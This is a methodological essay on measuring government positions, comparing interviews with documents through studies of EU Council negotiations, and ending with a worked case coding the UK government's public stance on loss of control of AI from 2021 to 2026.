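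Häge tested how much of the same information a computer could extract from the archives. Before ministers or ambassadors discuss a proposed law, officials of the Council's secretariat often write a report on the remaining disputes and who is on each side. Häge used a program to find every sentence in these reports that named a government, and recorded which governments supported each demand. Häge then used a statistical method called multiple correspondence analysis to place governments close together if they had supported similar demands.

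Häge applied this to 29 proposals that the DEU informants had also described. On average, the reports listed about 70% of the informants' issues among the main disputes. They listed all of the issues for 11 proposals and none for two. These figures probably overstate how well documents work in general, because he had to leave out 12 other proposals that had no Council report or whose report lacked the necessary positions.

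Häge compared governments' positions for only one proposal, the air quality law. The computer's ranking, from the weakest standards to the strictest, had a correlation of 0.88 with his own reading of the document and 0.74 with the DEU informants' placements, where 1 would be a perfect match. The first figure shows that the program read the document much as a person would. Only the second tests documents against interviews, and the two sources were not fully independent. The DEU data lacked a score on one of the two issues for 6 of the 16 participants compared, and Häge filled these gaps from the Council document, which probably made the sources look more alike.

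The comparison also exposed what appear to be two serious errors in the interview data. DEU informants had put Italy and Belgium at 100 on a scale about deadlines, which meant opposing any postponement. The Council document listed both among the governments asking for more time, so Häge moved Italy to 20 and Belgium to 10. Both governments may have changed their minds, since the document dates from nine months after the Commission's proposal, but an informant's mistake seems more likely.

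Documents also have a weakness, since they may not record a government's position. The reports mostly name governments that want changes, so Häge treated a government that made no demand as content with the existing text. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, Ireland and Romania all received the same score, close to the middle of the scale, because the program found no relevant demand from any of them. Bulgaria and Romania had not yet joined the EU. An informant could have said whether each of the other three supported the text, had no view or was withholding its view.

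### Documents first, interviews second

Wasserfallen and colleagues used both documents and interviews to build EMU Positions, a dataset covering 47 disputes over reform of the EU's Economic and Monetary Union during the eurozone crisis, between 2010 and 2015. They first coded positions from about 5,000 documents, including official papers and news reports. They then interviewed 29 senior officials from 10 member states, who had all been personally involved, to check the list of disputes, the scales and the positions.

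The documents alone gave positions for 54% of the possible pairings of a government or EU institution with a dispute. The interviews raised this to 73%, supplying about a quarter of the positions in the final dataset. More than a quarter of the possible positions were still missing, although this was one of the most heavily reported negotiations in the EU's history. Salience was harder to code from documents, so the researchers asked the officials about it, but they obtained scores for only 60% of the pairings.

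Where sources conflicted, Wasserfallen and colleagues tried three ways of settling on a position: using the most reliable source, averaging the sources by quality, and following the majority, with documents breaking ties. All three gave the same position in 92% of cases, which they take as a sign that their sources agreed strongly. But the three methods must give the same answer whenever a position has only one source, which weakens this evidence. A better measure would be how often documents and interviews agreed when both were available.

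Even that figure might be too high, because the interviewers showed officials positions they had already coded, and a busy official may accept a plausible answer without thinking about it. The researchers tried to prevent this by stressing that the positions came from media reports, which officials might be happier to correct than a scholar's work. In pilot interviews, officials were keen to point out complications. A stronger check would be to show the coded positions to a random half of the officials and ask the rest to place governments on a blank scale. If the first group's answers matched the codes much more often, the researchers would know that seeing the codes had influenced those answers.

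Asking officials to check an existing set of positions takes less of their time than starting from nothing. Each coded position also links to the documents behind it, so other researchers can check it. But Bicchi and Arregui caution that the method relies on media coverage, which is much thinner for most EU laws than it was for the rescue of the euro.

### What ministers say on camera

Since December 2009 the Council has had to meet in public when it debates or votes on proposed laws, and anyone can watch online. Wratil and Hobolt used the videos to build a dataset, DICEU (Debates in the Council of the European Union). They transcribed 89 debates among economic and finance ministers from 2010 to 2015. Coders rated each speaker's view of the proposal on a five-point scale from full approval to full disapproval. Agreement between coders, corrected for chance, was 0.82, which is high for a judgement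 of this kind.

To compare the debates with interviews, Wratil and Hobolt used a separate set of videos on 17 proposals, mostly from 2006 to 2008, that DEU informants had also described. Ministers publicly discussed 31 of the informants' 50 issues. Where possible, the coders placed governments on the informants' 0–100 scales, which gave 209 pairs of positions. The correlation between the two sources was 0.60, and the average gap was 23 points, almost the difference between voluntary and compulsory tests on the AI scale above. Two sources this far apart would usually agree on which governments wanted strict rules and which wanted weak ones, but would often differ on exactly what a government wanted.

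Some of the gap may reflect real changes, since informants described governments' first positions and some debates took place more than a year later. For debates within a year of the proposal, on issues that mattered a lot to the government, the correlation rose to 0.78. But timing and salience together explained only about 5% of the variation in the size of the gaps. Most of it must have other causes, such as mistakes by informants or coders, or ministers saying one thing in public and another in private, and the comparison can't show which source was right.

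Wratil and Hobolt also checked whether speeches predicted votes. Governments that mostly approved of a law in debate almost never opposed it later. Those that mostly disapproved still voted for it 82% of the time, perhaps because many had won concessions in the meantime or did not want to stand alone. The rest of the time they voted against it or abstained. The test is also narrow, because 74 of the 83 opposing votes and abstentions concerned the EU budget.

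### When to trust memory and when to trust the record

Bicchi and Arregui argue that interviews remain necessary because much of the negotiating happens in private, and because delegates may use public statements to hide what they want. The Council rarely publishes individual governments' positions, so even a very good language model would often have no text to analyze. Interviewers can also ask for exactly the information they need, including how much an issue mattered and how the talks unfolded.

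Wratil and Hobolt had more confidence in public statements, because they found ministers' speeches in the Council much franker than most speeches in parliaments. Ministers go into technical detail and advise one another on handling voters at home. A video also preserves what a minister said at the time, whereas an informant has to remember it. As memory fades, informants rely on clues such as the final outcome or their own political convictions, and researchers call the resulting error post-diction bias.

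A study can be distorted if informants remember governments' original positions as closer to the outcome than they were. Suppose government D wanted nothing in the rule about loss of control (0 on the AI scale), government E wanted a regulator with the power to block releases (100), and they settled on compulsory tests by companies (50). If informants' memories drift 40% of the way towards the outcome, they will place D at 20 and E at 80. The disagreement shrinks from 100 points to 60, and both governments seem to have got more of what they wanted than they did. Interviewing more people wouldn't help if all their memories drifted towards the outcome.

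Researchers can reduce errors of memory by interviewing officials within weeks of a negotiation, or by asking them to consult their notes from the time. A dated document can also correct the official's account and make the questions more specific. For example, an interviewer who brings a government's 2023 statement can ask "What did you mean by this?" instead of "What did you think in 2023?"

Replication is harder to fix. Confidentiality often prevents researchers from sharing transcripts, and an official who has since changed jobs may give a different answer. Bicchi and Arregui accept this, and add that measures of confidence can't be calculated for interview data. That seems slightly too pessimistic. The EMU Positions researchers rated the quality of each interview and the consistency of their sources, and the spread of several informants' answers gives at least a rough idea of the uncertainty.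 Interviews are also expensive and take up publicly paid officials' time, so it is reasonable to ask only what documents can't answer.

The debates also have gaps, since on average only about 13 participants, including the Commission, spoke in each one, although there were 27 or 28 member states. An interview may be the only source for a government that stayed silent. If a government spoke clearly about a specific clause, the video is better evidence of its public position than an official's memory, but the official may know more about what the government would have accepted.

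### An official's opinion and a government's position

In a DEU interview, the official is a witness who reports what a government wanted at a particular time. Officials can also speak in other capacities, and may switch between them mid-answer.

| What the official offers | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A personal opinion | "I think we could lose control of these systems." | What one official believes |
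| A witness's report | "In May our delegation asked for compulsory tests." | The government's position in May |
| An authorised statement | "My minister has approved this answer: we support compulsory tests." | The government's current public position |
| A prediction | "We would probably settle for voluntary tests." | What the government might accept |

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

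The survey is good evidence of how the opinions of people in government changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but those opinions are not the positions of any county or city, or of the United States. In the two surveys combined, 57% of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel well enough informed to make them. Many were therefore giving an opinion on something their council had probably never discussed. The question on regulation also had no "don't know" option.

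Surveys like this can still help answer questions about belief, but only if the sample includes the people the claim is about. A study of whether the US government is privately worried about loss of control of AI would need the views of a few dozen senior officials in Washington rather than those of 500 local politicians.

Views expressed in panel discussions may not represent a government's position. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) bases its profiles of 11 countries on six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025. The 29 panellists included serving officials and a former Indonesian trade minister, but also academics, lawyers and people from companies and charities. The session that covered Laos included a specialist from the United Nations Development Programme's office there, but nobody from the Lao government.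 Chua and colleagues state that speakers' views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations.

The researchers also acknowledge that the setting may have affected the discussion. Civil society panellists talked mostly about government policy and little about their own sector's work, perhaps because officials were in the room. Some countries had their own session, while others shared one. To fill the gaps, the researchers read official documents and other reports, then asked the panellists to review the profiles. This review probably removed factual errors, but it doesn't mean that the panellists' governments approved the profiles.

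Chua and colleagues conclude that catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI are "a major blind spot across the board" in Southeast Asia. They looked at what each country had done and asked people who knew it well, which supports their conclusion as a judgement about policy but doesn't establish that the region's governments are unconcerned. The organisers also asked panellists and listeners how governments should divide resources between existential risks and other harms. The respondents included students, researchers, company employees and government staff, so their answers measure attendees' interests. To learn about governments, the organisers could have asked each serving official whether their ministry had ever assessed the risk of losing control of AI, and whether it had adopted a position.

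### From Council negotiations to AI strategies

Bicchi and Arregui know of no other legislative institution that researchers have studied systematically in this way, but they suggest the methods could work elsewhere. Positions are harder to measure in national AI strategies than in Council negotiations.

In a Council negotiation, governments argue about a particular limit or deadline in a text, so an informant can say which option each one wanted. A national AI strategy seldom has an opposing version and nobody has to vote on it, so a government can leave phrases vague and publish the strategy without deciding what it thinks about loss of control. Häge points out that even in the Council, some governments do not have a clear position on every important issue when talks begin. On AI risk, an informant may often have no position to report, so the scale above would need the same "no position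 adopted" option as a written questionnaire.

Officials in Brussels also learn one another's positions by meeting regularly, so a DEU informant could identify other governments' positions as well as their own. An official who helped write Kenya's AI strategy had no such reason to learn Malaysia's position. Researchers would therefore usually have to interview officials from every country they wanted to cover, and couldn't check the answers by asking outsiders.

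The documents also differ. Häge used reports in which neutral officials recorded what governments had asked for in private, whereas governments write AI strategies themselves, for the public and for investors. His results therefore suggest that a good record of a negotiation can provide much of the information an interview would, but they give little support for treating AI strategies the same way. The closest equivalent for AI would be minutes of the talks that produced a summit declaration, but governments rarely publish such minutes.

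Finally, governments may be more candid in the Council than in talks about AI. Wasserfallen and colleagues argue that finance ministries had little to gain by misstating what they wanted, because they met every month, had debated the same subjects for decades and knew a great deal about one another. They say bluffing is more likely to work in international security, where institutions are weaker and governments know less about their rivals' aims. Talks about losing control of AI, particularly between the United States and China, are more like security negotiations.

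The EU findings should apply best where governments are negotiating a specific text on AI. The Council's talks on the AI Act would be a good place to start. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, too late for the latest DEU data, but governments argued over specific clauses, and many of the officials involved are probably still available to interview. Studies of UN resolutions or a future treaty could use the same scales for countries outside Europe.

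For governments that have published only a strategy, a researcher can work in the same order as EMU Positions: code the documents, list what they leave unclear, and then ask officials about those points. It helps to interview people from more than one ministry. A companion project to DEU studied how four EU countries had settled their national positions before going to Brussels, and found that government bureaucracies had considerable discretion. If a digital ministry and a security ministry describe their government's position on loss of control differently, the researcher should not average their answers, because the government may not have a single position yet.

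## A worked case: the United Kingdom's position on losing control of AI

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether, as of December 2026, the UK government considers loss of control of AI a serious risk that needs international action. Someone who read only one of the main documents could get the answer badly wrong, even though UK governments have published a lot about AI risk, in English, and the Prime Minister spoke about human control of AI on 30 November 2026.

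The question has two parts, because a government could consider the risk serious but prefer to deal with it alone. "Holds" refers here to the government's public position, not to what ministers privately believe. "Loss of control" has the same narrow meaning as in the sample codebook entry, so a general promise of safety doesn't count.

### The record from 2021 to 2025

In the *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, Boris Johnson's government said it would take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and "non-aligned" means that its goals differ from those people want it to have. The government's wording doesn't mention people being unable to stop such a system, so a strict coder might call it borderline. The government also wrote that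 its "first focus" was on the effects of existing systems. It promised to coordinate the assessment of long-term AI risks across departments and to work with security officials and researchers on preventing catastrophic ones, but neither promise involved other countries.

Rishi Sunak was more explicit in October 2023, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. This is one of the few British statements that indicate how likely loss of control is.

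Less than a week later, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which refers to substantial risks from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories resolved to intensify their cooperation on the risks of the most advanced AI. The declaration is the first item in the record that clearly supports both parts of the question. Because 28 countries and the European Union agreed the wording, Britain may have written it differently alone. But the UK government (2023) announced the declaration in a press release as an agreement on the need for governments to work together, so it is reasonable to attribute that view to Britain.

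The UK government's emphasis changed in January 2025, under Keir Starmer. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The section on safety calls for protecting citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI" but doesn't name any. It also recommends continued support for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

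Ministers commissioned the plan and presented it to Parliament, but the UK government labels it an "independent report". Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, led it and gives his own judgement in the first person. The government's commitments are in a separate paper, *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). Starmer endorsed the plan there, and the government fully agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations. It also promised to consult on a law to protect the country from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. "Critical risks" could include loss of control, but the government didn't say so.

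A month later the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. These are all forms of misuse, so someone who read no further could reasonably conclude that Britain had dropped loss of control from the institute's work.

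Ten days after the announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, filled the gap in a written statement to Parliament. Kyle (2025) cited the latest International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the full extent of these risks was unknown, but "we cannot afford to ignore them", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He made the same point in almost identical words in a letter that day to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, so the two texts should count as one piece of evidence.

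By 11 April 2025, Britain had replied to the UN's request for views on military AI. Like the other 30 governments' replies, Britain's didn't clearly describe loss of control. We know Britain wasn't indifferent to the risk, because Kyle had raised it in Parliament less than seven weeks earlier. So at least one concerned government left the risk out of its reply, though one case can't show how often this happens.

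### What changed in 2026

The growth plan remained in force for at least a year. In January 2026 the UK government published a progress report on it, with a foreword by the Prime Minister. In a speech that June, Starmer rejected removing AI's guardrails completely (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). The dangers he named in that passage were communities left behind, power concentrated in fewer hands, and children less safe online. Soon afterwards the official transcript has a gap marked "Political content redacted", so even a complete collection of speeches from the government's website would omit some of what he said.

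Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July, as the Carnegie Endowment noted that week. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of House of Commons committees. Byrne, a member of the committee, told him that companies were starting to use AI to improve AI without human involvement, which created "a new risk of loss of control". He asked how Britain would protect itself from this and from cyberattacks that use AI. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

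Burnham answered that humans had to remain in control of the technology. He quoted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had received from the institute's directors the day before. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

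Burnham's office set out the position in writing on the same day. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warns of a "dangerous tipping point" and calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants urgent international agreement on four safeguards:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
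- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first safeguard is almost the reverse of the definition of loss of control, so it is hard to read as a general promise of safety. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He aims to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

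The researcher also has to look for legislation and for the government's replies to other parliamentary committees. The government's statement of 30 November includes a bill on cyber security but no bill on advanced AI, nearly two years after the promise to consult on one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on AI regulation in September 2026, and the government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November. The delay is weak evidence of the government's position on loss of control, because the committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy.

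### Coding the record

The next table codes the main items for belief, priority and policy. "Belief" here means what the government stated about the risk, which may differ from what ministers thought.

| Item | Stated belief | Priority | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Serious in the long term (borderline passage) | Behind the effects of existing systems | Assess long-term risks across departments |
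| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Potentially catastrophic and hard to predict | Alongside misuse | Research and international cooperation |
| Action Plan and government response, January 2025 | Not named in the safety section or the response | Behind growth | Consult on a law against unspecified "critical risks" |
| Institute's change of name and Kyle's statement, February 2025 | Possible, extent unknown | Apparently behind misuse | Institute to help deal with it |
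| Reply to the UN, April 2025 | Not clearly described | No evidence | No evidence |
| Burnham's statement and evidence, November 2026 | Getting closer, and dangerous | Part of the top item on Britain's G20 agenda | Seek international agreement on safeguards |

The priority the UK government gives to losing control of AI has changed much more than its stated beliefs about the risk. The governments of Johnson, Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all acknowledged that advanced AI might not do what people want. Sunak treated losing control as a remote prospect, while Burnham told the committee that AI able to build better AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". He also described a "change in our posture", which is evidence that the government changed its position in November 2026 and didn't just choose stronger words.

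Careful coders might disagree about how to code "non-aligned" in 2021 or "critical risks" in 2025. The answer doesn't depend on these disagreements, because the Bletchley Declaration and Burnham's statements support a yes to both parts of the question even if every doubtful passage is coded as a no.

Single words and sentences from the record can easily mislead a coder. Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* reproduces a speech on AI sovereignty in which the technology secretary said that Britain should secure "greater control" over the issues that matter most. The danger in that passage is dependence on foreign suppliers, not AI escaping human oversight. Burnham's statement also calls for elected governments to shape AI's future, which is a third sense of control. A search for "control" would combine all three.

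A sentence in Clifford's plan is just as easy to misread. He writes that the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" seem much greater than "the risks from the opposite". Clifford is discussing whether AI progress will continue, and the opposite risk is that Britain spends too much on a technology that disappoints. The sentence should therefore not receive a code for AI risk, even though out of context it looks like a judgement that AI's dangers are small.

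Keyword counts in the press also need checking. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeats the news site TechCrunch's finding that a government plan of January 2025 never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". TechRadar calls this document the Plan for Change, but it describes growth zones and data sharing, which are proposals in the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The Action Plan has "safety" in a section heading, so the count is wrong for that document, though it may be correct for another.

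### Three readers, three conclusions

| Documents read | Likely conclusion | Assumption it leans on most | Evidence on that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 strategy only | Britain recognises the risk but treats it as distant and a matter for its own departments. | Currency | Later governments repeated the concern, but Burnham's treats it as urgent and international. |
| 2025 plan only | Britain has turned to growth and is no longer concerned. | Completeness | Kyle raised the risk in Parliament six weeks after the plan came out. |
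| All items | Britain publicly regards loss of control as a serious risk and wants international action. | Attribution | The Prime Minister took advice before speaking to a parliamentary committee, and his office published the same position. |

The first reader is right about recognition but wrong about international action. The reader was partly lucky on recognition, because nothing in a 2021 strategy could show that three later governments would still take the risk seriously. A measure of emphasis would also have ranked Britain low, since the strategy gives the subject only a few paragraphs in more than 60 pages. Yet those paragraphs refer to the risk more directly than the safety section of the 2025 plan does.

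The 2025 plan is reasonable evidence that growth had become a higher priority for the government. *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a move from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth", which is accurate as a description of tone. The government more or less agreed. In the ministerial statement that launched the plan, published by the UK Parliament, it said that Britain had led the world on AI safety and now had a responsibility to lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI". But the plan does not show that the government had stopped worrying, since ministers had asked Clifford for a plan about opportunities. Someone who drew that conclusion from the plan alone would also be relying on the attribution assumption, because Starmer's endorsement of the recommendations did not commit the government to every sentence of Clifford's reasoning.

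For the third reader, the main doubt is whether Burnham spoke for the whole government. There is good evidence that he did. A Prime Minister can usually commit the executive, and he told the committee that his comments were not "off-the-cuff". He had spoken to AI companies, other leaders and the institute. But he announced the Cabinet committee only that day, and the departments responsible for business, defence and the public finances may not yet have agreed what "retain control" requires of them. This uncertainty matters a lot when forecasting what Britain will do, though it has little bearing on a claim about the public position.

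### Does the government mean it?

A claim that ministers are worried would also rely on the sincerity assumption, and the evidence for that is mixed. The institute's letter is helpful because researchers seldom see the advice officials give a Prime Minister before he speaks. It shows that his statement matched what his experts had told him. But the institute is a research organisation within the science department, and its directors' opinion isn't necessarily the Cabinet's. The security services may also have their own views, though their conclusions are probably secret. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control quotes a speaker who said people would expect MI5 and GCHQ to be thinking deeply about AI's potential to cause harm.

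The timing of the statements gives some reason for caution about their sincerity. Of the two clearest British statements about losing control, one came just before Britain hosted the 2023 summit and the other just before it took over the G20 presidency. In both cases the Prime Minister had an audience of foreign leaders and stood to gain prestige by bringing them together. When the government was trying to attract investment in early 2025, it wrote mostly about growth. However, AI was also advancing quickly before both statements, so a sincerely worried government might have spoken at the same times.

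The government's spending is weak evidence of its position on losing control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The statement doesn't say how much is for testing, let alone for tests of loss of control. A government unconcerned about loss of control would still have good reason to pay for the rest, particularly since Burnham suspected that someone had used AI in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

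The law promised in 2025 would be a more credible signal, because it could burden companies that Britain wants to attract or keep, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Its absence does not prove insincerity, since governments delay bills for many reasons and Burnham had been in office for only about four months.

### What only the government can answer

The documents don't reveal how likely the government thinks loss of control is. The institute's own answer is "highly uncertain", and Burnham gave no estimate. They also don't show whether he wants a binding treaty or a joint declaration, or what he would give up to get either. Nor do they show whether loss of control now worries the government more than misuse, because he answered questions about both together. Three questions would settle most of this:

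1. *Within the next ten years, how likely does the government consider it that AI systems will act against human interests and people will be unable to correct or stop them?* Negligible / Low / Moderate / High / No assessment made / Assessment not public
2. *Would the government support a binding international rule that delayed the release of any AI model that failed independent tests for loss of control?* Yes / Only if the United States and China accepted it too / No / No position adopted
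3. *Will the law on advanced AI that the government promised to consult on in January 2025 include measures against loss of control?* Yes / No / Undecided / The government no longer plans this law

The first question is about belief, the second about a trade-off and the third about policy. A researcher could send them to the secretariat of the new Cabinet committee and ask which departments had agreed the answers. An MP could also put the second and third to ministers as written parliamentary questions, and a named department would then have to give a dated public reply. The first might get a franker answer in a confidential interview.

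### Three ways to write the finding

Burnham warned that humans could lose control of AI but did not say they probably would, and his advisers stressed their uncertainty. He called for international agreement but did not commit Britain to a treaty. It would therefore be an overclaim to write that "Britain believes that AI will probably escape human control and would support a treaty to stop it." That sentence also has no date, so a reader couldn't tell whether it described Sunak's, Starmer's or Burnham's government.

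Saying only that "Britain takes AI safety seriously" would be too vague. The statement is true, but it would have been just as true in 2021 or early 2025, and it would fit nearly every government with a national AI strategy. It doesn't mention loss of control, and it leaves out international action, which is half of the question.

The evidence supports something considerably stronger than that:

As of 5 December 2026, the UK government's public position is that people could lose control of advanced AI, that this would be dangerous, and that governments urgently need to agree on safeguards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out this position on 30 November 2026, before the Liaison Committee and in a statement from his office. Earlier governments recognised a related risk in the 2021 National AI Strategy and agreed to cooperate internationally on it in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Confidence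 is high that this is the government's public position, and moderate that loss of control is now among its highest priorities on AI. The public record does not show how likely ministers think loss of control is, or whether they would accept binding limits or slower growth to prevent it.

The finding will need checking again soon, because Burnham's office has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards include tests for whether people can stop or correct a model, they will be firmer evidence of policy. If they cover only cyberattacks and weapons, the claim about priority will look weaker, though Burnham's public commitment to human control would still stand.
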